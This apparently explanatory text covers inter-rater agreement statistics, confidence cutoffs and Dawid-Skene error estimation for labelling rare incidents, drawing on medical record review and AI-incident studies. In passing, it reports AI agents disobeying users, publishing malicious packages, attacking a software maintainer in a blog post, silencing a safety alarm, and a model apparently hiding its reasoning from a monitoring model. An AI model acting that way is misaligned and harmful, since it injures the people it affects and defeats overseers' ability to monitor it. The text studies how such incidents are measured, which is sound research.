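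The choice of weights can change weighted kappa considerably. Suppose two raters sort 100 incidents and agree that 80 are minor, 4 serious and 2 catastrophic. They differ by one step on the other 14, 12 between minor and serious and 2 between serious and catastrophic, with each rater giving the higher rating half the time. Ordinary kappa is 0.43, linear weights give 0.53, and quadratic weights give 0.65. A weighted kappa therefore means little unless the weights are reported, and researchers who choose the weights after seeing the data could choose the ones that show the most agreement.

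### Does rarity deflate kappa unfairly?

A kappa of 0.08 and an AC1 of 0.89 were calculated from the same answers, and researchers have argued for decades about which statistic better reflects how well raters agree. Some argue that kappa is low when one category is much more common than the others, even if raters agree well. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) relied on this argument, citing Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), when they reported percent agreement instead of kappa in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. Two members of the team independently labelled 100 cases in which AI coding agents had gone against what developers wanted, and their percent agreement was 0.78.

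In a veterinary example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026), two examiners judged whether the eyes of 60 dogs were healthy enough for breeding. They agreed on 53 of the 60 left eyes, or 88 per cent, but almost all of those were passes, and kappa was only 0.18. Kowalska and colleagues then altered the data so that the 53 agreed cases were about half passes and half fails. Agreement was still 88 per cent, but kappa rose to 0.77.

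According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, Gwet objects that kappa uses all the ratings to estimate how often raters agree by chance, although raters give many of those ratings for good reasons. AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* therefore presents AC1 as a "paradox-resistant alternative" to kappa.

The other side replies that a low kappa is a fair warning, because in these cases raters seldom agree on the rare answer. This was true for the dogs. At least one examiner failed 8 of the left eyes, but both failed only one of them, and agreement on fails was 22 per cent. In the altered data, both examiners fail the same 26 eyes. These imaginary examiners are much better at recognising the same diseased eyes, so it is reasonable that their kappa is higher.

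Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They had language models judge 300 chatbot responses, each in six languages, and checked whether each model's verdict stayed the same across the languages. On whether the chatbot had refused to answer, two models' verdicts matched across languages 99.89 per cent of the time, but alpha was 0.00 for both. One yes among 1,800 answers would give exactly those figures. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that such high raw agreement reflects how common one label is and isn't evidence of reliability. A third model gave the same answer every time, which leaves alpha undefined because the disagreement expected by chance is zero. AC1 would be 1, as it would for two safety experts who said no to all 10,000 reports and missed every incident.

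Menzner and Leidner raise the related objection that AC1 can be well above zero for raters who answer at random, as long as both draw from the same skewed distribution. In the running example, suppose two people ignore the reports and each say yes to a random 5.65 per cent of them. Their kappa is 0, but their AC1 is 0.88, almost the same as the real raters' 0.89. AC1 can even be high when raters never agree on a yes. If two raters each flag 50 of 1,000 reports and never flag the same one, AC1 is 0.89 and kappa is slightly negative. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* likewise reports that AC1 stays very close to percent agreement when all the agreement is on one answer.

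The running example can test both positions. Suppose that half of the reports are genuine incidents and the raters have the same sensitivity and false-positive rate as before:

| 50% base rate | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: yes | 2,462 | 1,288 | 3,750 |
| First rater: no | 1,288 | 4,962 | 6,250 |
| Total | 3,750 | 6,250 | 10,000 |

The next table compares this case with the original one and with raters who answer at random. The last row shows what share of the positive labels from a three-rater majority are wrong.

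| | 1% base rate | 50% base rate | Random answers, 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Positive agreement | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| False share of positive labels | 48% | 0.9% | 99% |

In this example, kappa and positive agreement are higher when the positive labels are more trustworthy, while percent agreement and AC1 are lower. AC1 is highest where about half of the majority's positive labels are false, and much lower where fewer than 1 in 100 are. Using AC1 here would mislead an organisation that wants to know whether reports labelled "incident" really are incidents.

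The first side is still right that kappa doesn't measure the raters' skill. For two equally good raters who err independently,

κ = π(1 − π)(s − f)² / (p(1 − p))

where π is the base rate, s the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and p the share of yes answers. Only s and f belong to the raters. They are the same in both tables, and kappa differs more than fivefold because the mix of reports differs. An organisation that tests its experts on a training set half full of incidents may measure 0.45 and then get 0.08 in daily work, although nobody has become worse at the job. Nor does a kappa of 0.08 make the votes useless, since about half of the majority's positive labels are still correct.

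Whether agreement on no deserves credit depends on the task. Menzner and Leidner compare two cases. Aircraft engineers who leave most boxes on a defect checklist unticked have done useful work, provided that they considered each box. People who look at an ambiguous drawing of a duck or a rabbit also agree that it shows no other animal, but that agreement is worth little. Incident screening is more like the checklist. Both raters dismiss 8,944 reports, only 9 of which are genuine. Negative agreement credits them for this without hiding their weak agreement on yes.

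Simulations haven't settled the dispute, because the statistic that performs best depends on what the researchers count as true agreement. Tian and colleagues review several of these studies. Gwet built a benchmark that assumes raters either know the answer or guess, and found AC1 the least biased. Grant, Button and Snook compared the statistics with raters' ability to tell real cases from others, and preferred Cohen's kappa and a related correlation. Xu and Lorber used three criteria of their own and ranked AC1 second to a statistic that, for yes-or-no answers, is twice the percent agreement minus 1. In the running example, that statistic is 0.80 for the real raters and 0.79 for the random ones, so, like AC1, it barely distinguishes between them.

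Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main statistic in advance and reporting it alongside percent agreement, the share of yes answers and at least one alternative statistic. For yes-or-no labels, an organisation could also publish the two-by-two table so that readers can calculate any of these statistics.

Summary statistics can be enough to recover much of the agreement table. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) asked paid annotators to judge how well documents answered search queries. One question was whether a document fully met the searcher's need, and only 11.8 per cent of the answers were yes. Fleiss' kappa was 0.41 and AC1 was 0.85. These figures imply that pairs of annotators agreed about 88 per cent of the time, but that when one said yes, the other did so only about 48 per cent of the time. Random answers with the same share of yes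 would have had an AC1 of 0.74.

### When agreement rises and the labels get worse

So far we have assumed that raters make mistakes independently. Tian and colleagues criticise earlier simulations of agreement statistics for making that assumption. When raters make the same mistake, they agree with each other, and no agreement statistic can distinguish this from agreement on the correct answer.

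The earlier example of badly documented incidents and alarming-looking ordinary reports shows that agreement scores can rise even when the raters have not improved. Each rater errs as often as before, but for two raters, percent agreement rises from 0.90 to 0.94, positive agreement from 0.13 to 0.43, and kappa from 0.08 to 0.40. Yet the majority vote catches fewer genuine incidents, and the share of its positive labels that are false rises from 48 to 83 per cent.

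Low agreement between individuals can also hide a fairly dependable panel, because merging answers averages out some of the random error. If R₁ is the reliability of one rater, the *Spearman-Brown formula* gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

R_k = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

Reliability here is an *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC). Schmidt and colleagues define ICC(1,1) as the expected correlation between two single raters' scores for the same item, and ICC(1,k) as the expected correlation between the average scores of two independent panels of k raters. Both suit studies in which different raters score different items.

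Averaging grades greatly improved reliability in Schmidt and colleagues' own study. Forty-six annotators graded 2,268 documents on a scale from 0 to 4, with at least three grades for each document. Alpha for a single annotator was 0.571 (95 per cent interval 0.535 to 0.604), which Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge is below the level that Krippendorff considers reliable. But they used the average grade for each document, and the reliability of those averages, ICC(1,k), was 0.802 (0.778 to 0.823). The Spearman-Brown formula gives nearly the same result, predicting a reliability of 0.80 for the average of three raters with an individual reliability of 0.572.

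A paper that reports only the agreement between individual experts may make its merged labels look less repeatable than they are. If a paper reports a panel's reliability, readers may mistake it for the agreement between two experts and think that individual experts agree more than they do.

Averaging helps much less in the running example, because individual reliability is so low. Three raters with an individual reliability of 0.08 have a combined reliability of only 0.20, and it would take about 47 of them to reach 0.80. Majority labels do better than averages because most yes answers in this example are isolated false alarms, which raise a report's average by a third of a vote but don't change its majority label. If two separate panels of three labelled the same 10,000 reports by majority, the kappa between their labels would be 0.40. An organisation that uses majority labels should therefore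 compare those of two panels directly, if it can afford a second panel for a sample of its reports.

High panel reliability does not prove accuracy. For a panel of three, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.66 for the raters with shared errors and 0.20 for the raters with independent errors. The higher figure is correct in that a second panel with the same training would give similar scores, but it would also repeat most of the false alarms.

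### The 0.80 convention and small samples

Many researchers compare their agreement scores with fixed cutoffs. The best-known scale comes from Landis and Koch, and *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives it in full. A kappa above 0.80 counts as "almost perfect". Below that, the description changes every 0.20, from "substantial" through "moderate" and "fair" down to "slight", and a kappa of zero or less is "poor".

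Landis and Koch acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary. Under Krippendorff's stricter convention for alpha, values above 0.80 support firm conclusions, and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones. For ICCs, James notes that researchers in medicine and psychology often treat values above 0.75 as strong.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the convention in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, which classifies 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. Two members of the team coded the incidents independently and then settled their differences. On a random sample of 150, alpha before discussion was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for how the system had failed. The coders also flagged incidents with a plausible worst case when reports couldn't confirm whether harm had fully occurred, and Cohen's kappa for those flags was only 0.58. Jiao and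 colleagues therefore treat their findings about failures as provisional and the worst-case flags as indicative. Agreement was lowest where the boundaries between categories are in dispute, such as between improper and malicious use.

These scores describe the sorting of events that had already met the study's definition of an incident. They don't apply to the earlier step of finding incidents among thousands of ordinary reports, where the same people might well have a much lower kappa. At a base rate of 1 per cent, raters who catch 95 per cent of incidents and err independently reach a kappa of 0.67 only if they raise false alarms on no more than about 4 in 1,000 ordinary reports. For 0.80 the limit is fewer than 2 in 1,000. The raters in the running example raise false alarms on 50 in 1,000. A rule that all safety labels must reach 0.80 would in practice rule out most work on rare events,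 or lead people to test their raters on samples with an unusually high share of incidents.

Cutoffs also don't transfer from one statistic to another. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the Landis-Koch scale to AC1. In the running example, the raters who never read the reports have an AC1 of 0.88, which that scale would label almost perfect agreement. The 0.78 that Tang and colleagues report is percent agreement, with nothing subtracted for chance, so it shouldn't be judged against Krippendorff's cutoff of 0.80. James cites a review by Klie and colleagues of 591 language datasets, which found that many papers report kappa-type statistics without considering skewed categories, sample size or the raters' expertise.

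Small samples also leave a wide margin of error around these scores. Kowalska and colleagues' kappa of 0.18 for 60 left eyes has a 95 per cent interval from −0.02 to 0.38, which runs from no agreement beyond chance to near the top of the "fair" band. Lambros and Wilson used weighted kappa to compare how security experts ranked the risks of language models with how often those risks appeared in incident data. They could compare only 17 risks and got a kappa of 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57. They concluded that they could not rule out chance.

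Rare answers widen the interval further. When both raters say yes equally often, Tian and colleagues give a large-sample formula for the variance of kappa that amounts to

Var(κ) ≈ (1 − κ)/N × [(1 − κ)(1 − 2κ) + κ(2 − κ) / (2p(1 − p))]

The last term grows as yes answers become rarer. If an organisation double-coded 150 reports from the running example, the number Jiao and colleagues double-coded, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.31. Even with 1,000 reports, the interval would include zero. For more than two raters, Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the variance formula SPSS and other programs used for Fleiss' kappa is not valid for calculating such intervals.

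Even these intervals are too narrow for rare events, because the formula works well only when every cell of the table has a reasonable number of reports. A random sample of 150 reports would contain one or two genuine incidents and, on average, about one report that both raters call an incident. Roughly a third of such samples would have no report with two yes labels, and kappa would then be zero or negative however good the raters were at dismissing ordinary reports. To collect even 30 reports that both raters call incidents, the organisation would have to pay both raters to read about 4,100 reports.

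## Confidence cutoffs and score thresholds

A simple vote count gives a hesitant yes the same weight as a certain one. Some studies therefore ask raters how sure they are and ignore any vote or incident that falls below a *confidence cutoff*, which is a minimum stated confidence or a minimum score.

Suppose that three experts judge the same report and rate their confidence from 1 (guessing) to 5 (certain). Expert A says yes with a confidence of 5, B says yes with 2, and C says no with 4. The label then depends on how the organisation uses these ratings:

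| Rule | Calculation | Merged label |
|---|---|---|
| Count every vote equally | 2 yes, 1 no | Yes |
| Drop votes with confidence below 3 | 1 yes, 1 no | Tie |
| Require a majority and a mean confidence of 4 among yes voters | (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5 | No |
| Weight each vote by its confidence | 7 for yes, 4 for no | Yes |
| Average a score from −5 (certain no) to +5 (certain yes) | (5 + 2 − 4) / 3 = 1 | Yes with a cutoff of 0, no with a cutoff of 2 |

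Dropping unsure votes can leave one person to decide. If B and C had both said no with a confidence of 2, only A's vote would remain, and the label would be yes although most of the panel said no. Weighting the votes by confidence would also give yes, by 5 to 4.

If a yes label requires a minimum mean confidence among yes voters, an extra yes vote can change the label to no. Suppose the minimum is 4, A and B say yes with confidences of 5 and 4, and C says no. The mean is 4.5, so the label is yes. If C switches to yes with a confidence of 1, the mean falls to 3.3 and the label becomes no. An organisation can avoid this by requiring at least two yes votes with a confidence of 4 or higher. Both rules ignore how confident the no voters are.

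Weighting votes by confidence is the same as averaging the scores and checking whether the average is above 0, but with an average the organisation can move the cutoff. For convenience, both methods assume that a confidence of 4 is worth exactly twice a confidence of 2, though the raters haven't said so.

### When confidence helps and when it hurts

Adding confidence to the running example shows what these rules do when incidents are rare. The three raters are as accurate as before, but each vote is now either confident (5) or unsure (2). In the first case, confidence tracks accuracy. A rater reading a genuine incident has a 50 per cent chance of giving a confident yes, 20 per cent an unsure yes, 20 per cent an unsure no and 10 per cent a confident no. For an ordinary report, the chances are 1, 4, 10 and 85 per cent, in the same order. In the second case, confidence carries no information,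 and a random half of all votes are unsure.

| Rule | Caught, informative confidence | False alarms | Caught, uninformative confidence | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 78 | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| Drop unsure votes, then take a majority | 74 | 9 | 54 | 204 |
| Majority and mean confidence of 4 among yes voters | 50 | 3 | 28 | 18 |
| Weight votes by confidence | 83 | 34 | 75 | 230 |
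| Average score of at least 2 | 49 | 2 | 40 | 10 |

(Ties count as no here, and so do reports on which every vote is dropped.)

If confidence is informative, weighting votes by it misses fewer incidents and raises fewer false alarms than the plain majority. Dropping unsure votes misses a few more incidents but removes most of the false alarms. If confidence is uninformative, both weighting and dropping votes do worse than the plain majority on misses and false alarms, because one confident mistake can decide a label. Requiring a high mean confidence misses at least half of the incidents in either case. With uninformative confidence, it does worse than plain unanimity, which catches 34 incidents and raises one false alarm.

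So an organisation should know whether its raters' confidence means anything before it builds a rule on it.

### Medical record review

Hospital researchers have the longest experience with these cutoffs. They estimate how often treatment injures patients by having physicians read medical records and judge whether the treatment or the disease caused a bad outcome. Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, still call such review the gold standard for research on medical error.

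The best-known example of a confidence cutoff is from the Harvard Medical Practice Study. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) reports its results, which are based on about 30,000 records of patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. Nurses and records analysts screened the records and flagged about 7,800. Two physicians then independently read almost every flagged record and rated, on a six-point scale, their confidence that an *adverse event* had occurred, which meant an injury from treatment that prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. The study counted an event if the average rating was at least 4. By that rule, adverse events occurred in 3.7 per cent of hospitalisations, and adverse events due to negligence in 1.0 per cent.

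*Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (Forster, Taljaard and colleagues, 2012) gives the wording of the scale. A 1 means no evidence that treatment caused the outcome, 2 means slight evidence, 3 a close call just under 50–50, 4 a close call just over 50–50, 5 strong evidence and 6 virtual certainty. A cutoff of 4 therefore splits the cases physicians are least sure about. Averaging can also produce odd results. Ratings of 3 and 4 average 3.5 and fall below the cutoff, while ratings of 2 and 6 average 4 and meet it, although one physician saw only slight evidence. In the Harvard study, a supervising physician provided some protection against this by reviewing the records on which the two reviewers disagreed about whether an adverse event had occurred.

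A second team reviewed 318 records from two of the hospitals to test the reliability of these judgments. The two reviews agreed on adverse events in 89 per cent of records, with a kappa of 0.61. They agreed on negligence in 93 per cent, but with a kappa of only 0.24. At least one review found negligence in 25 records, and both found it in 4 of them.

Agreement on negligence rose to a kappa of 0.49 when Brennan and colleagues counted any evidence of negligence instead of requiring a combined confidence above 50–50. They concluded that physicians often disagreed about how far the care had fallen short, and so about which side of the cutoff a record belonged on. Part of the increase may also have come from the looser rule producing more yes answers, which tends to raise kappa by itself.

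Thomas, Lipsitz and Studdert (2002) then examined how much the estimates depend on the rule, using 1992 hospital records from Utah and Colorado. *Incidence and Types of Adverse Events and Negligent Care*, an earlier study of hospitalisations in the same states and year, had used a nurse's screening followed by a physician's review, and found adverse events in 2.9 per cent of hospitalisations. The US Institute of Medicine had used similar data for its widely quoted estimate of deaths from medical error. Thomas and colleagues had 500 records independently reviewed three times. Kappa between the reviews was 0.40 to 0.41 for adverse events and 0.19 to 0.23 for negligent ones.

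According to California Healthline's *New Study Questions Results of 1999 Institute of Medicine Report*, the count of errors dropped substantially when the researchers required three reviewers to agree with high confidence instead of relying on one. Annual deaths could be from 50 per cent below to 30 per cent above the Institute's figure.

Researchers have not settled on one cutoff. The systematic review *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* covered eight studies, six of which judged causation on a six-point scale. Two of the six counted any score of 2 or more, and the other four required at least 4. On the scale that Forster and colleagues describe, a 2 means only slight evidence, so two studies could both report "adverse events" but count quite different things.

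Australian researchers had found a much higher rate of adverse events than the Utah and Colorado study, and the rates still differed threefold after adjustment for differences in method. Runciman, Webb and colleagues (2000), in *A Comparison of Iatrogenic Injury Studies in Australia and the USA. II*, examined whether reviewer behavior and quality of care could explain the remaining difference. If reviewers in one country are more willing to give a score of 4 than reviewers in another, the same cutoff will produce different rates from the same records.

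### AI incidents shared on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues used a score threshold in a similar way in their search for AI scheming, with a language model as the only rater for most of the work. They collected 3.4 million posts from X and had a cheap model discard the clearly irrelevant ones. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each of the remaining 183,420 posts from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of the evidence that an AI system had schemed or done something related, such as disobeying its user. The researchers counted the 895 posts that scored at least 5, then merged posts about the same event and removed those from experiments, which left 698 separate incidents.

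As in the hospital studies, the cutoff lies close to even odds. At 4, innocent explanations "remain plausible", and at 5 they are less plausible than scheming. Most of the incidents only just passed:

| Cutoff | Incidents that remain | Share of the 698 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 698 | 100% |
| 6 | 182 | 26% |
| 7 | 30 | 4% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.1% |

Three quarters of the incidents (516) scored exactly 5, so raising the cutoff by one point would remove them all. Lowering it by one point might add even more incidents than that, because the number of incidents rises steeply as the score falls, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues list only scores of 5 and above.

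The number of incidents near the cutoff also depends on the instructions to the model. The cheap first model was instructed to keep doubtful posts, whereas Claude was instructed to choose the lower of two scores when uncertain, to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, and to give 0 to any post without a transcript. A post that Claude could equally well have scored 4 or 5 should therefore have received a 4 and dropped out. The rule about transcripts did not exclude every post that lacked one, since one of the published incidents, in which an AI agent put malicious packages into a public software registry, rested on an email exchange.

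The score combines strength of evidence with seriousness, so a higher cutoff also excludes well-documented cases that are less serious. A score of 6 means there is strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity. To score 7, the behaviour must also involve several strategic steps or notable concealment. The 30 incidents that scored 7 or more are therefore both serious and well evidenced, but a count of all the well-evidenced incidents would have to include the 6s.

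To check the scoring, two expert reviewers separately scored 52 posts. The researchers used the mean of the two scores as the consensus, but if the scores differed by more than two points, the reviewers discussed the post. Agreement between the reviewers was 0.70 (quadratically weighted kappa). Of nine models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed best with the consensus, at 0.77, and was the most consistent when rescoring the same posts. Averaging its scores with a second model's did not help, so the final scores came from a single reading by one model.

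A kappa of 0.70 is reassuring about the scale as a whole, but it is weak evidence of agreement at the boundary between 4 and 5. With quadratic penalties, a one-point difference is penalised only 1/81 as much as the largest possible difference, yet it can decide whether a post counts. The researchers also chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour alongside posts without any, which makes high agreement easier to reach than in a random sample of reports. The model's 0.77 doesn't show that it was better than a human reviewer, because it was compared with an average of two people, which contains less random error than the single reviewer each human was compared with. A better test of the cutoff would be to ask reviewers only whether each of a few hundred posts that the model scored 4 or 5 should count.

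### Does the reported growth depend on the cutoff?

The main finding was that monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. The increase in incidents remained statistically significant when the researchers controlled for both.

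All of these comparisons use the cutoff of 5, and the paper has no breakdown by month and score, so it doesn't show whether incidents that scored 6 or 7 increased as fast. If each score had kept the same share of incidents throughout, a cutoff of 6 would have given about 17 incidents in the first month and 83 in the last, and a cutoff of 7 would have given about 3 and 14. Counts of 3 and 14 are too small to measure growth well, because they are compatible with a true increase of anywhere from about 1.3 to 25 times.

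The breakdown is useful because, when many reports sit just below a cutoff, a small improvement in the evidence people post can greatly increase the count. Suppose the first month had 65 incidents above the cutoff and 220 just below it, with a score of 4. If users then learned to post fuller screenshots, and a third of the 4s became 5s, the count would rise to 138 with no change in how AI systems behaved. These figures are invented, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that better reporting and wider use of AI agents could explain part of the growth.

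According to the model's instructions, the scores that should reliably indicate trends over time are 7 to 9. The published trend includes every score from 5 up, and 96 per cent of its incidents scored 5 or 6. The growth may well be real, given its size. Monthly counts at cutoffs of 5, 6 and 7 would show how much of it remains at the higher cutoffs, and would require no new labelling.

### Is one rater's 4 the same as another's?

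Most of these rules assume that a confidence rating means the same thing whoever gives it. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, collected ratings that put this in doubt. Three computer-science students read 156 short scenarios about an AI agent and chose whether it should act, ask for permission, request missing information or refuse. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. There was no answer key, but Pochampally compared each annotator with the other two on scenarios where those two agreed:

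| Annotator | Mean confidence | Median confidence | Matches the other two, all four answers | Matches the other two, act or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.49 | 5 | 78% | 90% |
| B | 3.30 | 3 | 74% | 82% |
| C | 4.99 | 5 | 80% | 84% |

Annotator C gave a confidence of 5 to every scenario but one. If confidence ratings were comparable across annotators, C should have been clearly the most reliable of the three and B much less reliable. B did match the others least often, so the ratings may contain some information, but the differences are small and the annotators' margins of error overlap. On whether the agent should act, C did worse than A. Students judging invented scenarios may also differ from experts judging real incidents.

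Pochampally declined to pool the ratings, compare them or use them as weights. A cutoff of 4 would have discarded at least half of B's votes and none of C's, often reducing the panel from three experts to two. Weighting would have given C's average vote one and a half times the influence of B's, mostly because C was more inclined to give a rating of 5.

Trained physicians differ at least as much. Forster and colleagues had 30 physicians rate the same 319 case reports on the six-point scale, after standard training and with every point defined in words. Four physicians had a median rating of 1, and another had a median of 5. With the usual cutoff of 4, one physician found adverse events in 7 per cent of cases and another in 68 per cent. Nationality, years of experience, earlier work as a reviewer and attitudes to patient safety did not significantly predict the ratings. The 30 physicians did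 not unanimously identify an adverse event in any case.

Even physicians with the same median used the scale differently. Two had a median of 3, but the middle half of one's ratings ran from 2 to 4 and the other's from 1 to 6. The first called 29 per cent of the cases adverse events and the second 49 per cent. When ratings are averaged, a rater who favours the ends of the scale also has more influence on the result than one who stays near the middle.

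One remedy is to judge each rating against the same expert's other ratings, for example by counting the top-scoring tenth of each expert's reports as incidents. This works only if the experts read a similar mix of reports, and it erases any real difference in how many incidents they recognise. It would also be useless for annotator C, whose ratings hardly vary. Another remedy is to ignore stated confidence and weight the experts by accuracy, which requires estimating how often each one errs.

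### Does confidence track accuracy?

When incidents are rare, people easily overestimate how informative a rater's confidence is, even with only one rater. A rater's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches their accuracy, so that, for example, answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. Ratings from 1 to 5 aren't probabilities, so one can only check whether answers with higher confidence ratings are right more often.

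In the running example, the raters whose confidence is informative would easily pass that check. Across all 10,000 reports, each is right on 99 per cent of confident votes and 71 per cent of unsure ones. But nearly all of those confident votes are no votes on ordinary reports. Each rater gives a confident yes to 50 genuine incidents and 99 ordinary reports, so only 34 per cent of confident yes votes are right, compared with 5 per cent of unsure yes votes.

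So this rater's confidence is useful for ranking reports, but taking "certain" literally would be badly misleading. An organisation that wants to test its experts should look at their yes votes separately, which requires enough genuine incidents with known answers. Without them, organisations usually check whether experts agree with their colleagues, but as in Pochampally's study, this can't show whether a confident dissenter was right.

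### Cutoffs and unprecedented events

Cutoffs may also remove the events that matter most. Experts are likely to be less sure about an event unlike any they have seen. If the early signs of a catastrophe are unfamiliar in this way, a confidence cutoff will discard them while keeping familiar accidents.

The size of the effect depends on the rule. Suppose that 10 of the 100 genuine incidents in the running example are unprecedented, and that each rater still says yes to 70 per cent of them, but never with a confidence above 2. A plain majority catches about 8 of the 10. Requiring a mean confidence of 4 among yes voters catches none, and dropping unsure votes also catches none. Weighting votes by confidence still catches 8 if the no voters are equally unsure. If the no voters are certain, it catches only 3, because one firm no then outweighs two hesitant yes votes.

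Some of the instructions in the X study could have this effect. For scores of 7 and above, the model had to assess whether a sceptical AI safety researcher would find the incident genuine and noteworthy. A score of 9 was for incidents that any such researcher would immediately recognise as significant. An event that researchers don't yet know how to recognise would be unlikely to meet that standard. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe one possible example, a screenshot that appears to show a model hiding its reasoning from a second model used to summarise it. They could not verify that the screenshot was authentic.

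However, novel incidents don't always have weak evidence. In the only incident to score 8, an AI agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library, after he rejected its code. The event had few precedents, but there was plenty of evidence because the volunteer documented it himself and the agent's owner later released the agent's instructions.

Defenders of cutoffs can reply that most low-confidence reports are weak. In the running example, 19 of every 20 unsure yes votes concern ordinary reports. In the X study, about 182,500 posts passed the first screening and then scored below 5. At two minutes each, one person would need more than 6,000 hours to read them, and most would be jokes, ordinary errors or claims without evidence. Counting these posts as incidents would not make any unprecedented event among them easier to find.

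As with vote thresholds, escalation needs a looser rule than statistics do. In the running example with informative confidence, removing the requirement for a mean confidence of 4 catches 28 more incidents and adds 69 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed incident is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. A strict cutoff is better for a trend line, as long as readers know it may undercount new kinds of event.

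Much of the conflict comes from asking for a single confidence rating when experts can be unsure for different reasons. In the water-utility case, one expert might be unsure because the report doesn't say what the AI agent had permission to do, while another might know all the facts but be unsure because no agent has silenced a safety alarm before. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that rates the first kind of doubt separately. For each event in the AI Incident Database, a language model gives a "confidence" rating that reflects whether the reports contained enough information to classify the event reliably. A cutoff on that rating would remove events with too little information without removing others just because they are unfamiliar, although new kinds of event may also be reported in little detail at first.

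The X study also had the model score novelty separately, under the heading "unknown unknown". The top score was for a highly novel incident that challenges key assumptions about how scheming will appear. Only the evidence score decided which posts counted, and the paper gives no results for novelty. Posts with a 3 or 4 for evidence and a high novelty score could go to a person who asks the poster for the full transcript. These posts could stay out of the incident count until the poster replies.

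## Estimating how often each rater errs, and correcting labels and counts

An organisation that can't rely on its experts' stated confidence can weight their votes by accuracy instead. Suppose first that it knows how often each expert errs. Before anyone votes on a report in the running example, the odds that it is genuine are 1 to 99. Each vote then multiplies those odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that vote on a genuine incident divided by its probability on an ordinary report:

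yes vote: s / f

no vote: (1 − s) / (1 − f)

Here s is the rater's sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate. Each yes from the usual three raters multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.05 = 14, and each no multiplies them by 0.3 / 0.95 = 0.32.

| Votes | Odds that the report is genuine | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three yes | 14 × 14 × 14 / 99 = 27.7 | 97% |
| Two yes, one no | 14 × 14 × 0.32 / 99 = 0.63 | 38% |
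| One yes, two no | 14 × 0.32 × 0.32 / 99 = 0.014 | 1.4% |
| Three no | 0.32 × 0.32 × 0.32 / 99 = 0.0003 | 0.03% |

A report with two yes votes out of three is therefore still more likely to be ordinary than to describe a genuine incident. The majority rule labels it an incident anyway, which makes sense only if a miss is more than 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

### A lone yes from a specialist

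If one of the three raters is instead a specialist who also catches 70 per cent of genuine incidents but has a false-positive rate of only 0.005, the specialist's yes multiplies the odds by 140. That vote alone would make the report 59 per cent likely to be genuine. If the other two raters both say no, the odds fall to 140 × 0.32 × 0.32 / 99 = 0.14, a probability of about 12 per cent.

Among the 10,000 reports, the specialist alone would flag about 51, and 6 of those would be real incidents. A majority vote would reject all 51. Rereading them is worthwhile if missing an incident is more than about 7 times as bad as a false alarm. When one of the usual raters is the only one to flag a report, the threshold is 71 times.

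A no from the specialist multiplies the odds by 0.30, almost the same as a no from any other rater, because the specialist misses just as many incidents. If the other two say yes and the specialist says no, the probability is 37 per cent, compared with 38 per cent when one of the usual raters dissents. Each rater therefore needs two weights, one for yes and one for no.

When incidents are rare, it is also harder for a single expert to outweigh other raters. In a lecture example from Zhao's *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise* (2026), an expert labels a sentence "positive", while a biased annotator and one who answers at random both label it "negative". The calculated probability that the sentence is positive is 93 per cent, but 45 per cent of the sentences in that example are positive. If only 1 per cent were, the same three labels would give a probability of about 15 per cent.

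### The Dawid-Skene model

Organisations seldom know their raters' error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them from the votes alone. In their data, anaesthetists had used a four-point scale to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery.

The model assumes that each item has a true label that nobody observes, and that raters err independently given that label. Each rater has a table of error rates, often called a confusion matrix, with one row for each true label. Each row lists how likely the rater is to give each answer when that label is true. For yes-or-no questions, the table reduces to s and f.

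If the true labels were available, anyone could count each rater's errors, and if the error rates were available, likelihood ratios would give the probable labels. The *expectation-maximization* (EM) algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Start with rough labels, usually those of a majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as correct and calculate the base rate and each rater's s and f. This is the maximization step.
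3. Use those rates to calculate the probability wᵢ that each report i is genuine. This is the expectation step.
4. Calculate the rates again, counting each report as wᵢ of a genuine incident and 1 − wᵢ of an ordinary report. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

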